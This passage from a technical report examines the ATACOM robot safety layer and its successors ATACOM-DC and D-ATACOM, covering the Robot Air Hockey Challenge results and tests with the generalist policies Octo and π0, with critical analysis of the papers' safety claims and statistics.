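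The trials also didn't test perception, because motion capture gave the robot accurate positions for the objects and the person. The results show that the layer can handle a real arm and complicated shapes when it has accurate positions, but not how well it would work with ordinary cameras.

### A competition with other teams

The experiments described so far all came from the group that developed ATACOM. A team from the Politecnico di Milano used the method in the Robot Air Hockey Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The competition wasn't fully independent, since ATACOM's developers helped to organise it and supplied ATACOM as one of the baselines. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024), which some of the participants co-wrote, reports the results.

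The qualifying round had three simulated tasks for a seven-joint arm: hit the puck past a moving opponent, defend the goal, and prepare a shot by moving the puck to the middle. Teams developed their policies in an idealised simulator. The organisers tested the policies in a different simulator with sensor noise, disturbances to the puck, loss of puck tracking and an inaccurate robot model.

Each task had 1,000 test episodes. In each episode, a robot received 3 penalty points if the mallet left its permitted area or height, 2 if a joint exceeded its range, and 1 if a joint moved too fast. Slow computation added 0.5 to 2 points. The table shows the success rate and total penalty points for four of the entries. RL3_polimi is the Milan team, which used ATACOM in the defending task but not in the other two.

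| Entry | Hit | Defend | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATACOM baseline | 18.4% / 23.5 | 36.1% / 33 | 30.1% / 0 |
| Planning baseline | 12.8% / 110 | 25.4% / 15.5 | 66.3% / 352.5 |
| RL3_polimi | 22.7% / 920 | 61.6% / 1.5 | 36.2% / 329 |
| AiRLIHockey (winner) | 54.9% / 327.5 | 84.5% / 88.5 | 90.3% / 132 |

The ATACOM baseline broke few limits. Every safety violation adds at least one penalty point, so at most 33 of its 1,000 defending episodes can have included a violation. But it was much less successful than the winner, which planned its motions by optimisation. Low penalties mean little without success. One entrant had no penalty points in any task but never scored a goal. Liu and colleagues write that only the ATACOM baseline combined reasonable behaviour with few violations, though they are judging their own method.

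The Milan team's defending policy is stronger evidence. It succeeded in 61.6% of episodes, the third-best result in that task, with only 1.5 penalty points. At most one of its 1,000 episodes can have broken a safety limit. A policy can therefore combine few penalties with a high success rate, and the baseline's modest results are probably partly due to its training.

The team first used ATACOM to control joint velocities, but the robot kept exceeding its joint speed limits. This is consistent with the method's formula, which has no term for limits on the command itself. They then switched to controlling accelerations, which makes joint speed part of the state, so the layer can constrain it. They found this mode difficult to implement and got it to work by restricting the accelerations to a narrow range.

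The result can't be attributed to ATACOM alone, because the team also penalised violations in the reward and trained the policy on gradually harder shots. Their controllers for the other two tasks didn't use ATACOM and collected 920 and 329 penalty points, but these tasks aren't directly comparable with defending. Hitting requires faster motion, and the winner also collected most of its penalties in that task.

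Another team, AJoy, had exactly the same success rates and penalties as the ATACOM baseline in hitting and defending. It may have submitted the baseline for these tasks, in which case its results add no new evidence.

In the tournament that followed, the robots played full 15-minute games. The Milan team used a program to choose between its defending policy and its other controllers. In the first round, the team collected between 196 and 321 penalty points per game, and any score above 135 counted as unfit for a real robot. Liu and colleagues blame a faulty implementation, and the penalties fell to between 44 and 95 after the team corrected it. Using ATACOM for one skill did not protect the robot while it was using or switching to another.

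Finally, the top three teams' policies played on real robots. None of the three had used ATACOM, so these games didn't test it, but they exposed a problem that would affect it too. Measuring the state, calculating an action and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds, in which time a mallet moving at 1 metre per second travels 4 centimetres. Motions that had been safe in simulation could become unsafe, so the organisers added their own safety layer. It checked each action before the robot carried it out, used inverse kinematics to keep the mallet at table height, and stopped the game when it detected a dangerous situation that it couldn't correct. The organisers also connected the mallet's rod to a gas spring and gave the mallet a foam core, so that it would give way if the robot pressed it into the table.

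## How do later versions move more freely and learn unknown constraints?

The original ATACOM slows a robot even when the robot is retreating from a limit. ATACOM with Directional Constraints (ATACOM-DC; Magliano et al., 2026) addresses this problem and appears to be the latest version. The original also needs a formula for every constraint, which Distributional ATACOM (D-ATACOM; Günster et al., 2024) addresses by learning constraints from data. *Manifold Generative Annealing for Contact Constraint-aware Impedance Control with Reinforcement Learning Prior* (October 2026) cites ATACOM and D-ATACOM but doesn't extend them.

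### Stuck at a limit

The slow retreat delays the robot by a fraction of a second in the wall example, but during training it can determine what a robot learns. For the master's thesis *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Quadruped Robot Locomotion* at the Politecnico di Torino, Magliano trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, to walk with ATACOM. The thesis also contains the first form of directional constraints.

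In one experiment, the robot's body had to stay at least 5 centimetres above the ground. Robots trained with the layer stayed close to this limit or below it throughout training, and almost 70% of their violations were smaller than 2 centimetres. A robot trained without the layer walked with its body at about 22 centimetres, so the limit should have mattered only early in training, when the robots still fell. Staying low brought some reward because it kept the episode from ending, and the layer made standing up hard because it also scaled down the motions this required.

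### Slowing only the approach

At each control step, ATACOM-DC checks whether the nominal action a would raise or lower each constraint's value. Once the layer has compensated for drift, the nominal action changes the i-th constraint at the rate

dcᵢ/dt = (J_k G)ᵢ a.

If this rate is negative, the robot is moving away from that limit, and the layer disables the constraint when it calculates the tangent basis. In the thesis, Magliano deleted the constraint's row from the matrix J. The 2026 version keeps the row, because matrices of different sizes are awkward to process when many simulated robots train in parallel. It changes the constraint's entry in the diagonal matrix A instead:

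αᵢ becomes μ_η if (J_k G)ᵢ a < 0, and stays αᵢ(μᵢ) otherwise.

Here μ_η is a large constant. The layer then computes a basis B_dir from the changed matrix J_dir = [J_k G, A_dir], and the controller becomes

(u, u_μ) = −J†ψ − λJ†c + B_dir a.

Only the last term differs from the original. A large entry in A has the same effect as a large margin. The slack can absorb any change, so the constraint hardly restricts the robot. An entry of zero would forbid any change in the constraint's value, even one that moves the robot away from the constraint boundary.

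The constant μ_η has to be large compared with the constraint's gradient, so exceeding every possible margin is not enough. In the wall example, a robot moving away from the wall keeps μ_η/√(1 + μ_η²) of its speed. In a room two metres wide, μ_η = 2 would exceed every margin but still remove about 11% of the speed, while μ_η = 100 would remove almost none.

When the robot is one centimetre from the wall, the nominal action (−0.5, 0.5) lowers k at 0.5 metres per second, so the layer disables the constraint. The robot then moves away at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.05. With the action (0.5, 0.5), the constraint stays active and the robot approaches the wall as slowly as before.

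The rule also lets the robot move faster between obstacles. In the middle of the 10-centimetre corridor, ATACOM-DC disables the constraint for the wall behind the robot, which raises the crossing speed from 0.21 to 0.27 metres per second.

### Whether the safety proof still applies

Magliano and colleagues argue, without proving a new theorem, that the original guarantee still holds given a perfect model and perfect constraints, because their method only changes what happens to safe actions. This is correct for a single constraint, because the layer disables the constraint only while its value is falling and otherwise works exactly as before.

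With several constraints, the argument also requires the final motion to be away from every disabled limit, as the nominal action was. Magliano and colleagues infer this from the assumption that the basis doesn't reverse the robot's actions. But the layer checks the nominal action before the remaining constraints reshape it, and the reshaping can turn the motion towards a disabled limit. The following counterexample is this report's own calculation.

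A point robot drives into a corner where two walls meet at 37 degrees. The first wall is again at x = 0, so k₁ = x. The second gives k₂ = −0.8x + 0.6y. The robot is one centimetre from the first wall, and its nominal action is (0.5, 0.5).

- The nominal action raises k₁ at 0.5 metres per second, so the first constraint stays active.
- It changes k₂ at −0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 metres per second, so the layer disables the second constraint.
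- The first constraint reduces the x-speed to 0.05 metres per second and leaves the y-speed at 0.5. With this motion, k₂ rises at about 0.26 metres per second.

The robot is now approaching the second wall with nothing to slow it down. The nominal action is the same at the next step, so the layer disables the same constraint again and the robot hits the wall. With λ = 10, the contraction term stops it about 3 centimetres beyond the limit. The original ATACOM would have kept both constraints active and slowed the robot in time.

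The proof's argument about the slack fails when a constraint is disabled. The original slack can't reach zero in finite time because α(μ) shrinks along with μ. Disabling the constraint replaces α(μ) with the constant μ_η, so the slack can fall to zero without slowing down.

Two constraints cause this problem only if their gradients point partly against each other, as in a corner sharper than 90 degrees, so the corner of an ordinary room is harmless. For an arm, the gradients of a joint limit and of a height limit on the elbow can form almost any angle, so the problem is harder to rule out. One repair would be to recheck the signs after the basis has reshaped the action, reactivate every constraint whose value would rise, and repeat until none does. Each round can only add constraints, so the procedure must end.

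### Legged robots and repeated violations

Directional constraints solved the problem in the thesis experiment with the 5-centimetre limit. The return (total reward per episode) and the violation rate both came close to those of a robot trained without the layer. But when Magliano raised the limit to 15 centimetres, the robots spent nearly 90% of the time below it, with violations spread evenly over the 10 centimetres under the limit. Magliano suspects the robots had learned to let the contraction term hold them up against gravity.

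The thesis therefore adds a memory of past violations to the correction. An exponential moving average,

e_t = c_t/W + (1 − 1/W)e_{t−1},

gives the most weight to recent errors, and the contraction term becomes −J†(λ_c c + λ_e e). Repeated violations thus produce a stronger correction than a single one of the same size. With both extensions, the final policy was below the limit about 25% of the time.

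That is a large improvement on 90%, but about the same as for the robot trained without any constraint. The effect is also surprisingly large, since with the thesis's settings of λ_c = 2, λ_e = 0.5 and W = 100, the correction for a constant violation grows by only a quarter, and slowly. Magliano warns that stronger corrections can also destabilise the robot, for instance by pushing it into the ground to avoid a low ceiling. The thesis's later experiments and the 2026 controller don't use the moving average.

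In the most demanding tests, the robot had to walk with its body below 15 centimetres or above 35 centimetres. It learned both but persistently broke the limits. The violation rate drops to almost zero only if one ignores violations of up to 10 centimetres in the first case and 15 in the second. Those tolerances loosen the limits to a maximum of 25 centimetres and a minimum of 20, and the robot's ordinary walk, at 22 centimetres on average, already meets both.

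Walking violates several of ATACOM's assumptions. The joints don't reach the commanded velocities instantly, and the height constraint measures the distance from the body to the lowest foot, which equals the body's height above the ground only while a foot is touching the ground.

### Tests in air hockey and with a drone

Magliano and colleagues tested ATACOM-DC in simulation on three robots. A seven-joint KUKA arm and a three-joint arm that moves only in the plane of the table each had to shoot an air hockey puck into a goal. The three-joint arm was controlled by either velocity or acceleration. A quadrotor drone had to follow a target along a figure of eight in a room with a large cylinder in the middle.

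Every policy was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), and each experiment had 15 independent runs. The baselines were the original ATACOM, D-ATACOM, and SAC without a safety layer. Safety was measured by summing max(k, 0) over all the steps of an episode. The paper shows the results as learning curves.

ATACOM-DC learned faster than the original ATACOM in every task and generally ended with better performance. The KUKA arm benefited most, shooting harder and scoring more often. Constraint violations were mostly similar to or lower than the original's, except in the first epochs, when the robots could move more freely. Later, the policies could move away from a limit quickly, so they spent less time near it.

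Plain SAC did better at the drone task and the acceleration-controlled hockey task, but only by breaking the limits, and its final policies still broke them. Magliano and colleagues write that ATACOM-DC stayed safe throughout training, although its faster motions may cause small violations in the KUKA task.

These statements are compatible only if "safety" means violations close to zero, which is how the paper describes all the ATACOM variants elsewhere. The first statement also comes from the comparison with SAC, which excludes the KUKA task because SAC couldn't learn it. In the KUKA task, the layer's model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting errors.

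The summed cost also doesn't show how serious a violation was. A cost of 0.05 can mean that the robot was 5 centimetres past a limit for one step, or 1 millimetre past it for 50 steps.

A separate test varied β, with five runs for each value. ATACOM-DC tolerated a low β much better than the original method, probably because it slows the robot only when it moves towards a limit. An engineer can therefore choose a wider margin with less loss of performance.

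### Learning which states lead to violations

Directional constraints still need a formula for every limit. A formula for the present state can also leave out a later danger, as when the robot in the corridor drove past its only exit. In a thesis on the method that became D-ATACOM, Guenster (also spelled Günster) explains that long-term constraints are hard to write in advance because the robot sometimes has to react long before it reaches the limit.

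D-ATACOM learns a feasibility value function, which predicts how much violation lies ahead if the robot continues with its current policy:

F(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ max(k(sₜ), 0) ], starting from s₀ = s.

If F(s) is zero, the robot will never break the limit under that policy. Suppose it will be 10 centimetres too close to an obstacle for ten steps, starting 50 steps from now. With γ = 0.99, F is about 0.58. If the same violation starts 500 steps from now, F is only about 0.006, because discounting gives distant violations almost no weight.

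A neural network learns F from recorded steps. Training reduces the difference between the value of a state and the sum of the present violation and γ times the value of the next state. The method therefore needs a measurement of k at each step but no formula for it. As training makes the robot safer, violations become rare and would disappear from the robot's limited memory of past steps. Günster and colleagues therefore keep a second, smaller memory for unsafe steps, so that the network continues to train on them.

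The layer differentiates the network to get the gradient of F and uses it like any other constraint gradient. The layer still needs the robot's own model, f and G.

This can also help robots controlled by acceleration, for which a limit on position alone fails. F depends on speed as well as position, because a fast robot close to a wall is more likely to hit it. An acceleration command therefore changes F immediately, and nobody has to add a speed limit to the constraint by hand.

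### From an estimate to a chance constraint

An average can hide a small chance of a serious accident, so D-ATACOM learns a distribution for the future violation instead of a single number. In the main version, this is a normal distribution with mean m(s) and standard deviation σ(s). The learned constraint is

k̂(s) = m(s) + wσ(s) − δ ≤ 0, with w = φ(z)/ρ,

where δ is a threshold and ρ is the accepted risk. The value z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ, and φ is the density of that variable. The sum m + wσ is the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over the worst share ρ of outcomes. If the learned distribution is correct, this constraint ensures that the future violation exceeds δ with a probability of at most ρ. It is therefore a chance constraint, but on the discounted total violation and not on each step.

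The weight w on uncertainty falls as the accepted risk ρ rises, from 1.75 at ρ = 0.1 to 0.80 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.19 at ρ = 0.9. Günster and colleagues used ρ = 0.9 in two of their three main experiments. The chance constraint then allows a 90% probability of exceeding δ, so uncertainty had little effect and the safety of the final policy depended mainly on δ. Consistent with this, their tests showed that when the algorithm was free to adjust δ, the accepted risk mattered mostly at the start of training.

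The normal distribution also describes some risks poorly. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of a constraint violation of 1 and a 95% chance of none. The average of its worst 5% of outcomes is 1, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.50. Günster and colleagues also tried a network that can represent distributions of any shape. It did slightly worse than the normal version in the navigation task, though they had tuned the settings for the normal version.

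The threshold δ can't be zero, because the network's output for m is always slightly positive and the layer would then treat every state as unsafe. A positive threshold also gives the layer a gradient to use, since the true F is zero throughout the feasible region and has a nonzero gradient only outside it, where F can equal δ.

After each episode, the algorithm compares the measured violations with a preset cost budget. If the robot has exceeded the budget, δ falls and the constraint becomes stricter; otherwise δ rises. In tests with a fixed δ, a low value kept the robot from exploring, which also slowed constraint learning, and a high value led to more violations.

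### Training the policy and the constraint together

Updating the learned constraint changes how the layer converts nominal actions into commands. An action that moved the arm quickly before an update may barely move it afterward. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts the reward for each nominal action, so every update would make its predictions wrong.

Günster and colleagues avoid this by predicting the reward for the command u that the robot actually executes, because the effect of a given command doesn't depend on the constraint. Training then repeats these steps.

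1. The policy proposes a nominal action a, and the layer converts it into a command u = W(s, a) with the current constraint.
2. The robot executes u. The algorithm records the states before and after, the command, the reward and the violation, and copies unsafe steps to the second memory.
3. It updates the feasibility network with a sample from both memories.
4. It updates the network Q(s, u), which predicts future reward from the executed command.
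5. It updates the policy by following the gradient of Q back through the layer to the policy's parameters θ: ∇_u Q · ∇_a W · ∇_θ π.

Because of the last step, the policy learns with the layer's current effect taken into account. One dependence on the constraint remains, because SAC rewards a policy for varying its actions and the amount of variation in the commands changes with the constraint. Günster and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible because the bonus for variation is small.

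### Comparison with other safe learning methods

Günster and colleagues compared D-ATACOM with RCPO, PPOLag, LagSAC and WCSAC, four methods that, like SafeVLA, use an adjustable penalty for violations. WCSAC bases the penalty on the worst outcomes instead of the average. The researchers first tuned each method for its best balance of performance and safety, which led to different limits on violations. All the tests were in simulation, with 25 runs for each method.

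| Task | Cost budget, D-ATACOM | Cost budget, others | Accepted risk, D-ATACOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 40 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Driving past another robot | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Air hockey with three joints | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the first task, a cart had to bring the tip of a pole to a target without letting the pole tilt more than 90 degrees. D-ATACOM learned fastest among the safe methods and had small violations. RCPO performed better but broke the limit about as much as unconstrained SAC. D-ATACOM's result depended on the generous budget, however. With a budget of 5 or less, it tightened its constraint until the cart stayed at the start, balancing the pole, instead of moving toward the target. WCSAC was much less sensitive to its budget. Günster and colleagues prefer D-ATACOM's behaviour where safety matters more than the task.

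D-ATACOM had its clearest advantage in the second task, where a TIAGo++ robot had to cross a room while a Fetch robot drove around and waved its arm. TIAGo++ could observe the position of Fetch's hand but not the arm's joints, so it couldn't calculate exactly where the rest of the arm was. D-ATACOM had fewer violations and higher rewards than all the other methods, and TIAGo++ actively moved out of the way only under D-ATACOM's policies. The layer uses a model of how TIAGo++ moves and the velocity of Fetch, while the other methods have to learn both through trial and error.

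In air hockey, D-ATACOM came close to matching the original ATACOM when the latter used a carefully designed constraint. With a naive constraint that ignored whether the arm could still stop in time, the original ATACOM performed and violated limits much like unconstrained SAC. This supports the case for learning long-term constraints, since the original method worked only when an expert got the formula right.

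D-ATACOM was safer here than the methods that penalize violations, but it learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards. The researchers suspected that the cause was pucks starting close to the edge of the table, which the arm can't hit hard without leaving its permitted area. When they left out those starting positions, D-ATACOM's rewards rose more than those of LagSAC and WCSAC, whose violations fell more than D-ATACOM's. D-ATACOM had been giving up difficult shots that the other methods took by violating the constraints.

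### The guarantee that is left

The theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes a known constraint function. D-ATACOM replaces this function with a network's learned estimate, k̂, so the theorem can at best guarantee that the robot stays in states the network classifies as acceptable. Even this guarantee may not hold during training, because a network update can change the acceptable set so that it excludes the robot's current state, even if the robot hasn't moved.

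If the estimate were perfect, m(s) would be at least max(k(s), 0), because the present violation is part of the future total. Any state with k̂(s) ≤ 0 would then satisfy k(s) ≤ δ, so the learned constraint would limit violations to δ but not rule them out.

No theorem bounds how far a trained network is from this ideal. In air hockey, the network's predictions were poor in the corners of the table, where the policy also performed badly. The network also predicts what happens next under one particular policy, so its estimate would no longer apply if someone replaced that policy with another, such as a generalist policy.

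Learning from data can compensate for errors in the layer's model better than a fixed formula can. Günster and colleagues added damping and random disturbances to the simulated arm without including them in the layer's model. Rewards fell as the disturbances grew, but safety stayed about the same because the recorded violations reflected the model's errors.

However, the robot has to violate the constraint to learn it. Günster and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to train on real robots, and such training was ATACOM's original purpose. Their air hockey robot even had to learn its joint limits this way, although the formulas for them are simple and exact. They write that D-ATACOM could easily combine learned constraints with known ones, but they didn't test this, and they don't specify what the layer should do when the two conflict. They also say the method can't yet solve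 the seven-joint air hockey task with equality constraints.

### Directional constraints with learned limits

ATACOM-DC's rule needs only the gradient of a constraint, so it also works with learned constraints. Magliano and colleagues added the rule to D-ATACOM for the three-joint air hockey arm. The robot learned faster and remained about as safe with velocity control, but the rule made no clear difference with acceleration control.

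Another version for the velocity-controlled arm learns k itself instead of the long-term value F. This is easier because the network can compare its prediction directly with the measured value, without relying on its own prediction for the next state. This version initially performed about as well as the others but had more violations. It outperformed them all after two further changes, which held δ constant and removed the initial phase in which the robot collects data without the layer. Most of the improvement in safety came from shortening that unprotected phase. Learning k directly suits robots that can stop immediately on command, but a robot with momentum still needs a constraint that accounts for future states.

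## What happened when ATACOM was added to generalist policies?

In the earlier tests, researchers built each policy for a single task, and most of the policies learned with ATACOM in place. A generalist policy learns what its actions do without ATACOM, so adding it later could make the policy worse at its task. Tölle, Gruner, Palenicek and their co-authors tested this in two 2025 papers. They report that with ATACOM, the robots stayed within their limits and on average completed their tasks about as often as without it.

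The first paper, from March, is three pages long and covers one task. Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned Octo to hit a puck on an air hockey table and compared its checkpoints (versions saved during training) with and without ATACOM. The second paper, from May, describes the air hockey test in more detail and adds another policy (π0), another robot (a Franka arm that picks up objects) and obstacle constraints built from camera images. The lead author's TU Darmstadt staff page, *Maximilian Tölle*, lists the first paper under the German Robotics Conference and the second under a workshop at ICRA, a large robotics conference.

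### Connecting a slow policy to a fast layer

π0 produces 15 nominal actions per second and the safety layer runs 60 steps per second, so the Franka arm gets four corrections for each nominal action. The layer designed by Tölle and colleagues keeps each nominal action fixed until the next one arrives, and meanwhile recalculates the drift compensation, the error correction and the basis B from new joint readings. With Octo, the rates are 12.5 nominal actions and 50 corrections per second, which is the same ratio.

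These corrections are especially useful when the policy outputs long chunks. If the robot executes a whole chunk from π0, the layer corrects the motion 128 times before a new image affects it. Octo's chunks are shorter; each has 16 actions and lasts 1.3 seconds.

Suppose that a hand is 5 centimetres above its height limit. The chunk moves it down at 0.2 metres per second for one second, and then up at the same speed for another second. Without the layer, the hand would go 15 centimetres past the limit, or hit the table on the way. With the Franka settings, a freely moving hand would slow down continuously and still be about 6 millimetres above the limit after the first second. (This is an original calculation for a continuously running layer.)

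During the next second, the hand would rise to exactly 5 centimetres, the height where the chunk was supposed to end. This works because ATACOM slows the hand by the same factor in both directions at any given height. ATACOM-DC, which doesn't slow a retreat, would leave the hand about 16 centimetres too high. The slow retreat that hinders a learning robot can therefore be useful when a policy executes a chunk of velocities without new images.

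Tölle and colleagues argue that the policy doesn't need retraining to work with the layer, because they can choose B to preserve the meaning of the policy's actions as far as possible. On the Franka arm, a command from π0 to bend the elbow still bends the elbow when the arm is far from its limits.

Both policies still needed fine-tuning for their tasks, π0 on about 300 demonstrations and Octo on 500. The team recorded all the demonstrations without ATACOM, so neither policy's training included the layer's corrections.

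### Picking up fruit and balls with π0

People recorded the demonstrations for π0 by steering the Franka arm with a virtual reality headset's handheld controller. They varied the positions of the fruit and the box, and added or removed other objects such as cans and bottles. The team then trained the whole network for 10,000 steps on one graphics processor.

The controller set the hand's velocity, but π0 had to output joint velocities, so the team used the measured joint velocities as training targets. These can differ slightly from the commanded ones because a real arm doesn't follow commands perfectly, but the team reports that the policy still worked well.

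The test had three tasks. In the easy task, the arm had to pick up a plastic fruit and put it into a box. In the medium task, it had to pick up a tennis ball while avoiding a large cardboard box about 10 centimetres from the ball. In the hard task, it had to pick up a given object with up to three obstacles in the workspace. A run could last at most 1,000 time steps. These were presumably policy steps, which would make the limit about 67 seconds. If they were steps of the safety layer, the limit would be only 17 seconds, which is shorter than the average successful run.

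With ATACOM, π0 succeeded more often on the easy task, slightly less often on the medium task, and noticeably less often on the hard task. Tölle and colleagues report that all the runs with ATACOM were safe. Without it, the arm frequently hit the table in the easy task and often knocked over obstacles in the other two.

A run could count as a success even if the arm knocked over an obstacle, so the paper also reports the share of safe runs that succeeded and the share of successful runs that were safe. Multiplying the latter by the overall success rate gives the share of all runs that were both safe and successful, which is probably what a user cares about most.

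The ordinary success rate can fall slightly even when the layer greatly increases the share of runs that succeed without a collision. In a hypothetical example, π0 completes 16 of 20 runs without the layer but hits something in 8 of those 16. With the layer, it completes 14 of 20 and hits nothing. The ordinary success rate falls from 80% to 70%, but the share of safe successes rises from 40% to 70%.

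It is hard to judge how large the improvement was in the real test. The paper presents the Franka success rates only in a bar chart, and neither the text nor the appendix gives the number of runs. If there were 20 runs per task, zero violations would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Reliably detecting a fall in success from 80% to 70% would take roughly 300 runs with the layer and 300 without, so the small differences in success may be due to chance. The difference in safety is more convincing, because π0 often hit things without the layer.

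The team judged success by eye, which is enough to tell whether a ball is in a box. Safety violations are harder to see, because a finger can brush a can without moving it, and the paper doesn't explain how the team identified them. The safe runs also relied on bounding boxes that the team itself drew.

The next table gives the average duration of successful runs.

| Task | π0 alone | π0 with ATACOM |
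|---|---|---|
| Fruit (easy) | 26 s | 24 s |
| Ball beside a box (medium) | 23 s | 30 s |
| Object among obstacles (hard) | 22 s | 22 s |

The overall averages were 23 seconds without the layer and 25 with it. The 7-second increase on the medium task fits how ATACOM works. With β = 10, a freely moving hand 5 centimetres from the cardboard box keeps only 54% of its commanded speed towards or away from it. The table also slows the hand. At a commanded speed of 0.1 metres per second, going down from 10 centimetres above the height limit to 1 centimetre takes about 2.2 seconds instead of 0.9, and going back up takes equally long. Each grasp near the table would then take 2.6 seconds longer, and a failed first attempt would double the extra time.

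The layer may have slowed the arm on the hard task even though the average times were equal. The averages leave out failed runs, and the layer made failures more common. If it mostly stopped the arm in the runs that would have taken longest, the average for the remaining runs would be lower. Without the layer, the arm could also save time by pushing obstacles out of the way.

### Why the layer helped with fruit but not among obstacles

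To grasp a small fruit such as a strawberry, the fingers have to come close to the table. If π0 commands the hand to go slightly too low, the fingers hit the table, and the impact can push the hand out of line with the fruit. Tölle and colleagues plotted the hand's vertical velocity in one such run. π0 corrected the height only after the impact, whereas the ATACOM layer would have slowed the hand beforehand. They attribute the better grasps and shorter times on this task to the absence of these collisions.

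The layer happens to suit this task because the best place for the fingers is just above the table. The layer stops them there but still lets them move sideways and close around the fruit. It also keeps the hand in positions covered by π0's training data, because the demonstrators didn't push the hand into the table either.

Obstacles can have the opposite effect. If a carton stands between the hand and the ball and π0 steers straight at the carton, the layer slows the hand almost to a stop in front of it. The layer can let the hand slide along the carton when the nominal action has a sideways component, but it doesn't plan a path around it. In the 2022 shelf experiment, a robot controlled by a simple formula with ATACOM often got stuck in the same way.

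Tölle and colleagues explain the lower success on the hard task only by saying that complex constraints make the task harder. Distribution shift may also contribute. A demonstrator would steer around the carton early, so few if any demonstrations would show the hand hovering in front of it and barely responding to commands. In that unfamiliar state, π0 could keep repeating the blocked motion. Without the safety layer, it would knock the carton over, continue to the ball and succeed.

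This weakens the claim that no retraining is needed. The layer can keep the robot safe without retraining, but a policy trained to continue after an intervention might complete more tasks. In the shelf experiment, too, policies that had learned with ATACOM did better than the simple formula. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) applies this idea to generalist policies, combining safety filters with more diverse demonstrations. A direct test for π0 and ATACOM would be to add demonstrations recorded with the layer on and see whether success on the hard task rises.

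### Octo at the air hockey table

Air hockey is much faster than picking up fruit, and a mistake can drive a heavy KUKA arm into the table. The team fine-tuned the small version of Octo for 50,000 steps on 500 simulated shots played by a classical planner. The model's input included a camera image, a picture of the goal, the joint angles and speeds, and the puck's exact position and velocity.

The May paper reports tests of five Octo checkpoints, saved every 10,000 training steps, on 500 simulated episodes each, with and without ATACOM. Octo stayed within its limits at every checkpoint with ATACOM but broke them heavily without it. Both versions scored in about half of their episodes and improved during training.

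The chart shows the largest violation in all 500 episodes. This is a demanding test for the version with the layer, because a single bad step would show up. For one checkpoint, 500 episodes without a violation put the true rate below about 0.6% of episodes, with 95% confidence. But the chart doesn't show how often violations happened with Octo alone, because one extreme episode determines the value.

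The sizes of the violations are also hard to interpret. The chart's scale is marked up to 0.5 but has no unit, and the constraints measure different things. A value of 0.1 could mean that the mallet was 10 centimetres outside its permitted area, or that a joint's angle was about 5% further from the middle of its range than permitted.

With 500 episodes per version, a difference in success rate of less than about 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The data therefore support the claim that the layer didn't reduce success much, but a loss of a few points is still possible. Tölle and colleagues take the high success rates as a sign that ATACOM wasn't too cautious.

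This is surprising because they used β = 2, which slows the robot much earlier than the β = 10 they used for the Franka arm. If the side limits were 45 centimetres from the middle of the table, even a mallet on the centre line would keep only 72% of its commanded sideways speed, and a mallet 10 centimetres from one side would keep about 22%.

The listed constraints may explain this. They limit the mallet on both sides but at only one end, apparently the robot's own. If so, a stroke towards the opposite goal doesn't approach any limit on the mallet's horizontal position, and the layer hardly slows it unless a joint is near the end of its range. A task with a limit directly behind the puck could show a much larger loss. The paper also reports only goals for this task, and a slower shot can still score.

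Octo's mallet hit the table even though Octo outputs only horizontal velocities. The paper doesn't explain why, but the conversion to joint velocities could contribute. The joint velocities needed for a horizontal motion change as the arm moves, so holding them constant for a full action of 0.08 seconds can bend the mallet's path. At 1 metre per second, a path with a radius of 0.8 metres deviates from a straight line by 4 millimetres during one action. If part of that deviation is vertical and nothing corrects the height, the height errors can add up over successive actions.

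If this is what happened, much of the improvement may come from having any height correction, rather than from ATACOM in particular. The organisers of the Robot Air Hockey Challenge had used inverse kinematics to hold the mallet at table height, and a similar correction would have been a useful baseline here. The May paper compares ATACOM only with no safety layer in both of its experiments. Tölle and colleagues write that other safety layers could in principle replace ATACOM, which they chose for its robustness and simplicity.

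After the simulated tests, the team ran Octo with ATACOM on a real air hockey table. They considered Octo too dangerous to run there without the safety layer because it might strike the table hard, so there is no real-world comparison. They report that the robot performed reasonably and stayed within the constraints, despite differences between the simulator and the real table. They published videos but no success rate or number of attempts.

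In this test, Octo received simulated images instead of images of the real table. A motion capture system tracked the puck, and a simulator recreated the scene from these measurements and the joint readings. The test therefore ran the layer on a real arm with imperfect motors, but Octo still received the kind of image it had trained on.

The March paper instead says that the checkpoint tests took place on the physical system and that Octo scored less often alone than with the layer. The May paper says that the tests took place in simulation and that success was about the same. The May paper is more plausible about where the tests took place, since it describes Octo alone as too dangerous for the real table. Its finding of similar success is also safer to rely on, because it states the number of episodes.

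### General policies, narrow tests

π0 and Octo are generalist policies, but the team had fine-tuned each of them for the kind of task in the test. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a user asked the robot to do something new, such as opening a drawer or wiping up a spill. Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated general tasks only to a limited extent, because their focus was on safe execution.

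The correct constraints depend on the task, even though the layer's formula doesn't. For example, a robot can't wipe a table if a height limit keeps its whole hand above the surface. The team could choose suitable constraints in advance for three known tasks, but with open-ended instructions, the constraints would have to change with each request.

Tölle and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that nobody can list every constraint for an open-ended task beforehand. They suggest having a language model write the constraints before the robot starts, which wouldn't slow the policy down. They call this idea "code-as-safety" but didn't test it. The safety layer wouldn't enforce any constraint the language model left out.

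The tests also didn't cover moving obstacles. The May paper mentions people and animals that enter the robot's workspace as a reason for having a safety layer, but the obstacles on the Franka's table were objects such as boxes, cans and bottles, which don't move by themselves. The team had switched on drift clipping in both set-ups, but it had no effect because the drift was zero. How a generalist policy would cope when the layer pushes its arm away from an approaching person is still unknown.

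### Newer generalist policies

Octo and π0 both date from 2024. No published test appears to combine ATACOM with a newer generalist policy, such as π0.5 (the successor to π0) or GR00T N1 (a model for humanoid robots). The staff page at TU Darmstadt lists no later paper on combining ATACOM with generalist policies. Magliano and colleagues tested the 2026 version, ATACOM-DC, with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

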